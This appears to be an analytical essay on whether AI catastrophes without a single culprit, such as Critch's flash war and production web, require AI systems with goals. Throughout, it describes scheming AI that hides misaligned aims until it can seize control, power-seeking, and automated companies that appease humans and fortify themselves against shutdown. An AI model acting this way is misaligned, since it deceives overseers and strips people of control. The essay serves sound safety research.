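# Do AI catastrophes without a single culprit require AI systems with goals?

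## Catastrophe with and without a scheming AI

Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI concerns the loss of human control over the future, and it describes two ways this could happen. In the better-known account, an AI system acquires an aim that its makers did not intend. It hides the aim, behaves well while people can still correct it, and seizes control once it is strong enough to succeed. In the other account, many AI systems run companies, advise ministers, trade with one another and produce entertainment. Each does roughly the work that somebody gave it, and none hides an aim or plans to seize control, but people still end up with no real say over what happens to them.

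Writers who favour the account without a scheming AI usually describe a danger that would remain even if scheming were prevented. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that humanity could lose control even if developers succeed in keeping AI systems from seeking power or scheming. If that is right, a laboratory could show that its models have no hidden aims and the danger would remain. But if some step in the account implicitly requires an AI with dangerous goals, the two dangers have a common cause, and work on one would help with the other.

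### Scheming, power-seeking and alignment

Scheming means hiding misaligned aims from overseers to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer more specifically in terms of training, as an AI that understands how its developers are training it and performs well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such an AI must understand its own situation, have a goal that extends beyond the current training episode, and reason that playing along for now serves that goal. Carlsmith nonetheless put the chance of getting a schemer at about 25 per cent, assuming that developers use baseline methods to train a model of somewhat better than human ability and that the model is coherently goal-directed.

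An AI system seeks power when it tries to gain resources, influence or control, usually because these help it achieve its other goals. Carlsmith worries about scheming because, if good behaviour in training is a decent way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, including goals that have nothing to do with ruling anybody. Power-seeking is broader than scheming because it can also happen in the open. For example, a company that buys up its rivals seeks power without deceiving anyone about it.

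An AI system has intent alignment when it tries to do what its principal, the person or body it acts for, wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave this definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) and meant it to describe an AI's motives, not its competence. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. By the same reasoning, an aligned AI could make a very large mistake. The definition also concerns only the AI and its principal, so an AI that tries to do what a mining company wants is aligned with that company even if the result harms people downstream.

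Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise, since nobody is sure how to apply words like "intention" to a machine. We cannot infer a system's aims from its training objective. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not try to maximise it.

Obedient AI can also lead to power concentration, where a few humans keep control and the rest lose it. 80,000 Hours interviewed the researcher Tom Davidson about how AI-enabled coups could let a tiny group seize power. That would be a catastrophe for most people, but some humans would still be in control. In the purest versions of the account without a plotter, everyone loses control, including the owners and officials who benefited from AI early on.

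### Multipolar scenarios and agent-agnostic processes

A multipolar scenario is a future in which many AI systems, firms or states hold power and none dominates; a unipolar one has a single superpower. A scenario can be multipolar whether or not its AI systems have goals. For example, it could contain a hundred powerful AI systems that are all schemers. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) drew attention to processes that tend to produce the same result whichever agents carry out their steps.

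Critch illustrates a robust, agent-agnostic process with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front, who choose the route, may change several times and the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one walker away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to separate that person from the group. Critch suspects that some routes to AI catastrophe are similar, in that aligning or shutting down a particular system or company would not stop the process, and might be harder than changing the conditions that drive it.

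The example is good, but every walker in it has a goal, which is to get dinner. It shows that the outcome does not depend on any particular agent, but not that the outcome could happen without goals.

Another of Critch's stories comes closer to that. Two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. Each sets its system to retaliate with full force if it detects an attack. One day a system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everybody. Critch then retells the story with human officers who read the system's output and have public instructions to retaliate, and the ending is the same. The detection systems need no aims in either version. The purposes that matter are those of the two governments, and both versions share the practice of answering a major threat with a major threat.

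Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote under the name tkgilbert that "agent-agnostic" describes settings where roles explain more than particular agents do. On this view, someone trying to understand why a market fails should ask whether it has monopolies, where regulation fits in and whether unions exist before asking what any one firm is likely to do. Critch considers this approach compatible with explanations that name agents. The claim that many agents together destroyed humanity, with none chiefly responsible, and the claim that competitive pressure produced processes that shut humans out can both be true of the same events, much as chemistry and biology both describe a human body. The first description suggests giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside, while the second suggests reducing the competitive pressure. Critch thinks both remedies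 are valuable and arguably necessary.

### The incoherence objection

A schemer must keep the same hidden aim across many tasks and conversations, act harmlessly in all of them, and then follow a long plan through to the end. According to the incoherence objection, AI systems behave too erratically for that. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual takeover story assumes both that a system has the wrong objective and that it optimises for it coherently over a long horizon, and that a language model is not an optimiser until training makes it one. They divide a model's errors into bias, the tendency to reach the same wrong result, and variance, the inconsistency between attempts. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. In their experiments, it grew as models reasoned for longer and took more actions. They expect the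 failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

Multipolar scenarios seem to avoid this problem because the consistency appears to come from the AI systems' surroundings rather than from the systems themselves. An automated firm that makes erratic decisions loses business to a steadier rival, and the economy goes on automating. Firms or states that hold back tend to lose ground to those that do not. This competitive pressure stays constant over the years, so automation can continue without a plan that any AI system has to remember.

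That may be too quick. A firm whose management software changed its plans for the business every day would not outcompete its rivals, so the systems in these scenarios probably need some consistency of their own, if only in pursuing quarterly sales. It is harder to say how much consistency they need and whether it is the kind that the objection calls into doubt.

### From "Moloch" to gradual disempowerment

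The idea of a catastrophe without a culprit is older than today's language models. Critch lists "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, among its forerunners. Alexander asks who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it, and he names a demon, Moloch, because no actual person fits. Competition keeps the system going, because those who give up something they value for an advantage displace those who refuse, until everyone has given it up and nobody is ahead.

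Two years later, Alexander applied the idea to automated business in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, which starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders want a comfortable retirement, and a parent uses the car to drive a child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business-running software, and each replacement increases profits. If an algorithm-run fund owned the company and its customers were other companies of the same kind, the economy could keep growing without serving any human purpose. In the simplest version, a firm that turns steel into mining robots trades with a firm that uses mining robots to get steel, and the two could continue forever.

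Alexander was not convinced. The first companies have to sell to humans and the first investors have to be humans, so a closed loop could form only by accident, or through many layers of firms each serving the layer below it slightly wrongly. (In a small accident of this kind, two pricing algorithms once drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.) Alexander expected superintelligence to arrive in a laboratory before any such economy could grow. Even if the economy came first, Alexander argued, automated corporations at least as clever as humans would pose the same difficulties of goal alignment as any other powerful AI, because a corporation whose only aim was to maximise shareholder value might destroy a great deal to achieve it.

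Policy researchers have made a similar argument. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents, since both categories direct attention to the last person or machine in the causal chain. They proposed a third perspective, structural risk, for harm that arises from the way technology changes the situation in which people compete. Their test is whether the level of risk would have changed much if one agent had behaved differently. They suggested that it may be more useful to ask how a slope became steep enough for an avalanche than what set the avalanche off. They also cited a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would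 make the car look bad beside its competitors. The crash did not involve a machine with a wrong goal, but it was also far from humanity losing control, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not present it as an example of that.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an essay from the same year, does deal with loss of control. It rejects the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise, and describes two other catastrophes. In the first, society goes out "with a whimper". AI is much better at pursuing what people can measure than what they care about, so police forces reduce complaints instead of crime and companies profit by manipulating their customers, until human intentions no longer shape what happens. In the second, society goes out "with a bang". Training happens to produce systems that seek influence, and these systems make themselves useful and appear harmless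 until a crisis from which humans cannot recover.

Christiano calls these the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", so the essay assumes misaligned AI even though it has no lone mastermind. The influence-seekers that behave well for strategic reasons are schemers, although the essay doesn't call them that.

Critch's 2021 essay is bolder on this point. In its main story, the production web, automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need or serve humans, and Critch argues that fixing individual systems would not be enough to prevent this. But the companies come to pursue objectives at odds with human survival, so the story may still depend on misaligned AI. Two reviewers, writing beneath the essay, disagree on a closely related question, how much AI catastrophe depends on agency. One praises the essay for showing that AI catastrophe "is not about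 agency", but objects that it assumes an economy that always makes the most efficient change. The other agrees that some important problems don't involve agency, but thinks the biggest ones do and calls the essay a distraction from them.

The most recent major work, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), explicitly contrasts its account with stories of abrupt takeover. It describes people gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human work and thought on which those systems depend. 80,000 Hours stresses that the AI systems in this account are not actively deceptive and follow human directions. It also lists reasons for doubt, including the view that AI that does not scheme is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.

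So the dispute depends on two questions. The first is what goals, if any, the individual AI systems in these scenarios must have, at which steps, and how steadily they must hold them. The second is whether the scenarios are any less likely if AI systems are too incoherent to scheme.

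## What it means for a scenario to need a goal

In Critch's restaurant example, the group arrives no matter who walks in front, but it would never have set out if nobody had wanted dinner. So whether the walk "needs a goal" depends on what we mean. We could be asking who has the goal, what it is about, how long it lasts, or how consistently its holder pursues it across contexts. We could also be asking whether the outcome depends on the goal or only comes sooner because of it.

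These questions can have different answers in the same case. Suppose a shipping company uses one AI model to answer customers and another to set prices. The company has aimed to grow for thirty years, while each model only tries to finish its current task. The claim that "the system wants growth" is then true of the company but false of both models. A goal can also be long-lasting without being consistent across contexts, or consistent without being long-lasting. A trading program might pursue profit in one market for a decade and never pursue it anywhere else, whereas a chatbot might favour the same brand of shampoo in every conversation, though no conversation lasts more than a few minutes. A schemer needs a goal that is both long-lasting and consistent, so evidence that AI systems behave inconsistently between contexts is strong evidence against schemers but much weaker evidence against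 systems like the trading program.

### When a machine has a goal

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List gives three conditions for being an intentional agent. The entity must have beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires or goals, which represent how it would like things to be. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes there to get it meets all three. The conditions don't require a brain, and List thinks companies, states and sophisticated AI systems can meet them.

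We can't simply open a machine and find a desire, so many philosophers start from behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. With the physical stance, we use the object's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. With the design stance, we assume that the object will do what it was designed to do, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what it is made of. With the intentional stance, we treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that something really does have beliefs if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour with the intentional stance.

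By that standard, many things have goals. Dennett applies the strategy to a chess computer, which will not take a knight because it does not want to lose its rook, but also to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground. If lightning has goals, then every AI catastrophe involves goals and the question is no longer interesting.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a stricter standard, which Bennett calls the unity condition. Talk of goals is worthwhile when it shows that many behaviours have something in common that a mechanical description would miss. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. A physiologist who described each movement would probably find no feature that these movements share and the animal's other movements lack. Once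 we know that the animal is looking for food, we can see what the movements have in common and predict the next one. A thermostat hardly has a goal by this standard, because it closes one switch at one temperature and the mechanical description leaves nothing out.

List also disagrees with Dennett's view that being predictable in this way is what makes something an agent. For List, it is only good evidence that the three conditions hold. The difference matters for catastrophe scenarios, which put AI systems in circumstances that nobody has observed. A sales agent may behave for years exactly as if it wanted to maximise sales, and anyone who assumes that it does will predict its behaviour well. But its record in ordinary business is weak evidence of whether it would still make the sale if doing so meant poisoning a city's water.

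*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's argument written for people who work on AI safety, recommends that they stop arguing about whether future systems will "be agents" and instead discuss how far it makes sense to treat those systems as agents. One way to do this is to go through a scenario step by step and attribute to each AI system the weakest goal that would still produce the step.

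### Four levels of goal

The least demanding level is a fixed response, where a system reacts in a set way to a trigger. A thermostat works this way, as does a warning system that launches a counterattack whenever its sensors indicate an attack. Such a system doesn't have to remember anything or choose between means, and it only has to work when triggered.

A local objective is an aim confined to one task or one firm's business that does not concern who controls the world. A program that negotiates the price of a steel shipment has a local objective if it can bluff, wait or offer faster payment depending on what the seller does. Pursuing a local objective can still do a lot of damage. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions an experiment in which an agent learned to chop trees as quickly as possible in a place where they were plentiful. When the researchers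 moved it to new environments, it deforested them. Its aim did not concern who owned the forest or what would happen afterwards.

A standing objective lasts for months or years and covers many tasks. For example, management software might run a construction company with the aim of making it grow. It would hire staff, take out loans, buy land and lobby for looser planning rules, and it would have to coordinate all of these actions. This aim may be no broader in subject than the steel negotiator's, since both concern one firm's business, but pursuing it requires far more consistency.

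A takeover goal is an aim whose pursuit includes removing humans from control. The influence-seeking systems in the second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* have takeover goals. An AI system could have one without valuing control for its own sake. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) distinguishes final goals, which an agent values for their own sakes, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. An AI whose only final goal was to make paperclips would acquire an instrumental takeover goal if it concluded that people were in the way.

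This raises a problem for the whole scheme. If any capable system with a standing objective would sooner or later conclude that people were in the way, then the distinction between standing objectives and takeover goals would be worthless, and a scenario that needed one would need the other. Thorstad separates three claims that tend to run together in arguments of this kind:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
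- Many such agents will in fact pursue power.
- They will pursue it to such a degree that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Most people want money because it helps with nearly everything, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but that would give it no reason to disempower anybody. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the third claim, the one a takeover requires.

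Thorstad also argues that language models understand instructions too well to follow them to absurd conclusions. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question seems to be poor evidence of what it would do after two years of running a business under pressure. This objection weakens Thorstad's reassurance but does not show that the third claim is true.

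Tarsney has more sympathy for the idea that power-seeking is a default. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, admitting that this is a substantive assumption, and draws its utility function at random to represent our ignorance of its final goals. Roughly, something is a convergent instrumental goal if an agent with a randomly drawn utility function would be more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney finds that power qualifies under several definitions of power. But often we cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they give until we know what it wants. For example, whether a copper mine or a newspaper would make an agent more powerful depends on whether it needs copper or votes.

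According to Tarsney, the prediction is more useful for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. In a multipolar scenario, no single system has that chance, at least until late in the scenario. Tarsney's result therefore gives less reason to expect an ordinary business aim to become a takeover goal there than in a scenario with one dominant AI. The result doesn't rule this out, and standing objectives deserve more suspicion than local ones.

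The levels measure how much of a goal a system has, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A system that gives a fixed response but controls a nuclear arsenal is much more dangerous than one that has a standing objective but runs a bakery.

### Swapping the agents and making them obey

We can check whether an outcome depends on a particular agent's goal by replacing the agent, keeping the roles and incentives the same, and seeing whether the outcome changes. For example, we might replace the software with a human officer, or one company with another. Critch does this with the production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, giving versions of the story in which companies automate either managers or engineers first. If the ending stays the same, the roles explain it better than the particular agents do, which is what tkgilbert meant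 by "agent-agnostic".

The swap test can't detect a goal that every candidate shares. If we replace one hungry walker with another, the group still reaches the restaurant, but if we replace all the walkers with people who have just eaten, it probably won't. So we can learn about a goal from a swap only when the substitute lacks that goal.

The other test is to suppose that each AI simply obeys its owner instead of pursuing its own aim. If the catastrophe still happens, it does not need misaligned AI, so this is the right test for the dispute over misalignment. The catastrophe might still need AI with goals, because carrying out somebody's wishes for years is itself a lasting goal and requires consistent behavior throughout. An obedient manager told to make a company grow pursues growth about as steadily as a manager who loves growth.

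Obedience can also mean either following orders as given or serving the owner's wishes. An owner who orders faster growth presumably wants to stay alive too. An intent-aligned AI would take this into account, but an AI that only follows orders would not. Some scenarios may therefore pass the test if the AI only follows orders but fail it if the AI is intent-aligned.

### The flash war

Critch's shortest story, the flash war, is a good place to try both tests. The war starts when an AI system for monitoring weapons malfunctions. In version 1a the retaliation is automatic, and in version 1b human officers carry it out.

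Critch has already done the swap for the decision to retaliate, and the war still happens. The detection system is an AI in both versions, but it is easy to swap too. An exhausted analyst or a radar with a faulty chip could raise the same false alarm. None of these substitutes needs to share a goal with the AI, so we can learn something about goals from this swap, unlike the one on the way to the restaurant.

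The story also passes the obedience test. In 1a, the system retaliates because its government configured it to. The government did not want a war over a false alarm, but the failure comes from a malfunction, not a competing aim. Even a system with intent alignment could therefore start the war. (Whether a capable, aligned military AI would make such a mistake is a separate dispute.) No AI in the story needs more than a fixed response.

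The scenario requires both a malfunction and a standing threat that turns the malfunction into a war. If neither country had promised annihilation, the false alarm would lead to a telephone call rather than a war. Critch accepts that the flash war could count as an accident and that less error-prone detection would make it less likely. But deterring threats with threats is also an essential cause, as are the distrust between the two countries and the lack of any way to de-escalate.

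The AI systems need little consistency to cause a war, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each country's system has a one in a thousand chance per year of raising a false alarm that leads to retaliation, and that these failures are independent. Over fifty years, the probability that at least one of the two systems raises such an alarm is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. This result doesn't depend on any persistent aim, since purely random errors would be enough, and more erratic systems would make war more likely.

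The swap changes the odds, though not the ending. Officers can doubt an alarm, ask for confirmation or hesitate, and an automatic system may do none of these. Critch similarly argues that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace, so extinction might be more probable in a fast one. Critch doesn't think slow wars are safe, however, since each side could reluctantly keep building more lethal autonomous robots until nobody was left. Automation therefore speeds up the catastrophe in the flash war and perhaps makes it more likely, but isn't necessary for it.

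The flash war shows that an AI catastrophe is conceivable even if no AI has a real goal. It shows little about the slower scenarios, because the whole disaster happens in one step. A fixed response can launch missiles, but it could not do the sustained work those scenarios involve, such as managing a construction company, running a mine, negotiating contracts or keeping a factory supplied for ten years.

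### Has the goal only moved up?

Each government in the flash war still has a goal, since it tries for years to deter the other. A sceptic could say that Critch has moved the goal from the machine to the state, and that stories about automated economies move it from the AI to the firm or the market.

This is more than a figure of speech only if a state or a firm can literally have a goal. List argues that some can. Economists and international relations scholars explain the behaviour of firms and states by treating them as rational agents with their own aims. If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without attributing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has them. On this view, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" need not be shorthand for a claim about Microsoft's managers.

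List does not extend this to every group. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because nobody explains anything by treating them as one. Workers who go on strike, or villagers who cooperate to provide some public good, do act together, but the agents are still the individuals. A market seems closer to the villagers than to Microsoft. Its members jointly produce growth, and prices arguably represent information about the world, but it is hard to find anything in a market that represents how the world should be. So it is easier to attribute a goal to a firm or a state than to the economy as a whole.

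Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop rather than calling the economy an agent. The loop keeps favouring faster production processes and eliminating slower ones, whichever jobs companies automate first. A thermostat is also part of a control loop and, as we have seen, it hardly has a goal. If Critch's description is right, an economy could keep moving in one direction without having a goal of its own. It is still an open question whether selection among firms is strong and steady enough to have the same effect as a goal.

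For readers who still want to treat such processes as agents, Critch offers an informal definition with two conditions. The boundary between the process and its environment must cut across the boundaries of the agents that carry it out, and the process must tend to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of those agents. A company might qualify because it includes what its accountant does at work but not at home, and it carries on if the accountant resigns. Critch thinks this framing might lead to interesting research, but advises against using it to read the stories because it would cause more confusion than it is worth.

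The advice is sound because neither condition mentions beliefs or goals. A process could meet both conditions without meeting any of List's three. Showing that competitive pressure is an agent in Critch's informal sense would therefore not show that it has goals.

### Why a firm's goals may differ from its members' goals

Firms can have goals of their own, but a firm made of coherent AI systems can still be incoherent, as a simple voting problem shows. Suppose three AI advisers vote on a firm's investment decisions. Let p be the claim that demand will rise and q the claim that credit will stay cheap. The advisers agree that the firm should build a new factory only if both are true, and they vote as follows.

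| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | yes | yes | yes |
| Adviser B | yes | no | no |
| Adviser C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each adviser is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q", which is a contradiction. This is called the discursive dilemma. In an earlier paper, List illustrates it with a court of three judges and reports the philosopher Philip Pettit's argument that any group may face it when it tries to form collective judgments.

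The problem can arise without the word "and". *Paradoxes*, an introduction to the theory of collective judgments, gives the example of a panel of climate experts. A majority accepts that carbon dioxide emissions are above some threshold, and a majority accepts that temperatures will rise by at least two degrees if emissions are that high, but a majority denies that temperatures will rise that much. Nor is the problem limited to majority voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a well-known paradox in voting between three or more alternatives reflects a more general impossibility, and List and Pettit later proved a comparable result for judgments on connected claims. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) compares the two results.

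The firm could avoid the contradiction by voting only on p and q and drawing the conclusion from the results. It would then build the factory, although two of its three advisers think it should not. Now suppose that the factory requires a third condition, r, and that each adviser doubts a different one of the three. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the firm builds the factory even though all three advisers think it should not. List notes that in extreme cases like this, a group can hold an attitude that none of its members shares. The members' attitudes still determine the group's, but we cannot work out the group's attitude on an issue from theirs on that issue alone.

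A group can also be steadier than its members, so the second half of the assumption is wrong as well. If three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. Three copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote between them would help less. Firms also have budgets, contracts and written plans that keep a policy in place while the staff change. We therefore can't infer how erratic a firm built from such models would be from measurements of a single model, because the firm could be more erratic or less.

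The discursive dilemma and the voting calculation show only that coherence at one level does not determine coherence at another. The first concerns judgments made at one time, and the second concerns a single question with a right answer, so neither shows that a firm full of erratic AI systems could pursue growth for decades. To find out whether one could, we have to look at how the particular firm works.

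The objection that the goal has moved up to the firm is strongest while the firm still has people in it. Owners and managers can then maintain the standing objective, and the AI systems need only local ones. As the firm replaces its people, fewer places remain where the objective could be. List notes that AI systems, once in operation, do not need human participation in the way that group agents do. In a company with no staff and a board that no longer follows its work, the objective has to be in the owners' old instructions, in the software, or in the way many programs work together. If a single program keeps the company growing for years, that program has a standing objective, whether or not we say the company has one too.

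## The production web, step by step

Critch's production web is a story about companies of this kind, with no staff and boards that can no longer understand what the companies do. Critch, a mathematician who once worked as an algorithmic stock trader, published it on 31 March 2021. It has four versions, in which different agents take the same steps, so that readers can compare them. Humanity dies out in all four, and no single person, company or AI system is the cause, although in one version several companies have very dangerous aims.

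### From management software to extinction

Version 1a begins with an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing technology firms turn it into "management assistants", which read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage staff directly and even settle conflicts between employees. It spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so even reluctant ones have a strong reason to use it.

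More automated companies deliver faster, handle more deals and negotiate more inventively. The most automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy. New "precision manufacturing" companies join them, with robots that can build almost anything given materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these companies can operate without input from anyone outside the group, which makes them a web. One of them develops an engineering version of the assistant that can write software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years most companies in the web have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

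People do well at this stage because goods are very cheap. But the companies switch to purely digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits. Antitrust policy doesn't help either, because it is based on how consumers fare, and they benefit from the low prices. Board members worry that they can't tell whether the companies are serving people or "merely appeasing" them.

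Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The companies no longer have to appease people, and their activities benefit people less and less. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need but the machines don't, gradually run out.

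Critch loosely describes each company's objective as maximising production in its own sector. The true objective is a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices in the early days of the software boom. Training produces an objective that works well for the first few years and stays in place when circumstances change, although nobody in the story asks for endless production.

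*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, retells the story with a different origin for the objectives. In this version, the software learns to pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status by imitating human business leaders. This makes the companies' persistence easier to explain. Executives already pursue market share for years, so software that imitated them well would do the same without a developer having to give it a new goal.

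### What changes when other agents take the steps

In version 1b, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. They hand their projects to a coding assistant, and some companies use it to build automated negotiators because they need to make deals faster. A company in the web later develops a management version of the assistant, which decides what to build next and instructs the coding software. The same jobs disappear as in 1a, but in a different order.

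Version 1c gives human institutions a better chance. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions, so the companies don't have to abandon ordinary banking. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their business objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries regulate more loosely to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose significance. When citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find that doing so would require a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them, and the web stays in operation.

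In all three versions, automation increases and human control decreases until no humans are left. This proves nothing by itself, because a writer can give a story any ending. Critch instead appeals to the reader's judgement. Someone who finds the stories fairly easy to imagine probably finds the market forces behind them fairly realistic, whichever jobs are automated first.

The companies' trained objectives also stay fixed. Versions 1a and 1c describe them in the same words, and 1b refers back to 1a for this part of the story. The variations therefore test whether the order of automation and who handles the money matter, but they can't show whether the objectives matter. None of the four versions combines equally fierce competition with software that strongly prefers to keep people alive and in charge, which is what we would need to test that.

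### How competition keeps the story on course

A control loop corrects departures from a course. In the production web, a company departs from the course when it keeps people in a job that software could do faster. Its prices stay high and its deliveries slow, customers go elsewhere, and it either automates or closes. Either way, the economy has one fewer slow process. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch makes this point about the banks, which are replaced by automated rivals in one version and automate themselves in another. The loop requires only that somebody ends up handling money at machine speed. In version 1c it also works on countries, because a government that regulates strictly loses business to one that doesn't.

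Critch and Russell distinguish the competitive pressure to work faster inside a company from the pressure to complete deals faster, which gives companies a reason to prefer automated partners. Suppose a builder uses software to buy steel that it needs by Thursday. An automated mill confirms the order in a second, while a mill with a human sales office replies the next morning. The builder has no preference for machines over people, but it chooses the automated mill because it confirms sooner, even if the other mill's steel is just as cheap. This second pressure explains why automated companies would form a web instead of remaining scattered among human customers and suppliers.

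The loop works only if slow companies lose. The reviewer objected that big companies can remain inefficient for a long time and that customers can turn against a company that automates, but expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors.

The objection is especially strong for the industries Critch chose. Utilities are often regional monopolies, and construction and real estate depend on permits, land and local politics. A water company with no rivals can keep its human managers for decades without losing customers. But a web that can operate without outside input needs companies from these sectors.

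The size of automation's advantage also matters. To take some invented figures, if automated companies start with 1 per cent of sales and their sales grow 10 per cent more each year than those of other companies, they will reach half of all sales in about 48 years. With an advantage of 50 per cent a year they need only about 11 years, and with 2 per cent they need more than 230. So even if markets are inefficient, the story could still happen, but people might have several generations to notice the trend and pass laws about it. Version 1c partly answers this, since competition between countries weakens the laws too. But a government can tolerate slow growth for as long as its voters and its army do, so the pressure on countries is probably weaker than on companies.

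### What the AI systems have to want

People supply the motives for adopting the software. A manager wants less work, an owner wants higher profits, and a chief executive fears a cheaper rival. They would buy the software even if it were as passive as a spreadsheet. Once it manages employees, it needs a local objective, such as finishing a building on time, to choose between different ways of managing them.

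Trade doesn't require anything more, since the builder's purchasing software can stop tracking the deal once the steel arrives. Programs with such narrow aims can still have large combined effects. Critch and Russell give the example of the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

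Regulators lose track of the companies even though no AI system is trying to hide anything from them. In 1a the companies choose digital currencies because banks are slow, and the missing paper trail is a side effect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss of control through small, apparently sensible decisions that each save time or money, while people lose the skills they would need to take charge again. Boards could remain formally in charge throughout. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that operators on the battlefield may have only seconds to check a target that a computer suggests, and that in studies of similar situations people tend to trust the machine uncritically. Directors have more time, but in the story they face far more decisions than they could review.

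A company needs a standing objective to keep growing after its last employee has left, because its decisions have to fit together over years. Critch and Russell point out that some systems of production already run without people, such as algal blooms, which live on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poison swimmers. A bloom has no standing objective, but it does the same thing everywhere. A construction company has to respond to new prices, materials and competitors, so the comparison probably understates what a company needs to keep running without people.

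The goal behind "merely appeasing" is harder to identify. The phrase could describe an ordinary commercial relationship. A baker stops baking for a village when the villagers run out of money, and nobody would accuse the baker of deceiving them. A company with a standing objective would do the same. But appeasing people can also mean keeping them content so that they won't interfere. A company that did this would have to see people as a threat to its plans, treat them well while they could shut it down, and stop when they no longer could. It would have a takeover goal, and if it also hid its reasons from its board, it would be scheming.

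We could tell these apart by asking what the company would do if people could still pay but no longer shut it down. The baker would keep selling bread, but the appeaser would stop. Critch's wording fits the appeaser better, since the companies start to neglect people once they no longer need to appease them.

If we prefer the commercial reading, the story has to explain why people stop being worthwhile customers, since they own the companies and could spend the dividends. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that companies that pay profits to households would probably lose out to companies that have no effective owner or that belong to other companies, because these can reinvest everything. Eventually almost all demand would come from companies' own investment, and any humans who still received profits would be like parasites on a stronger organism.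 This account doesn't require any AI system to see people as a threat, but it does require competition strong enough to eliminate companies that pay dividends. Christiano has calculated that companies that reinvest slightly less than their rivals would lose ground extremely slowly.

The "well-defended" facilities are ambiguous too. A standing objective is enough to explain fences and cameras that protect a warehouse full of robots from thieves. But for the story to work, the defences must keep out owners, courts and armies. Competition can't easily have produced such defences by eliminating companies that lacked them, because nobody seriously tries to shut the web down until it is too late. This suggests that either the companies prepared for a shutdown attempt or something else protects them.

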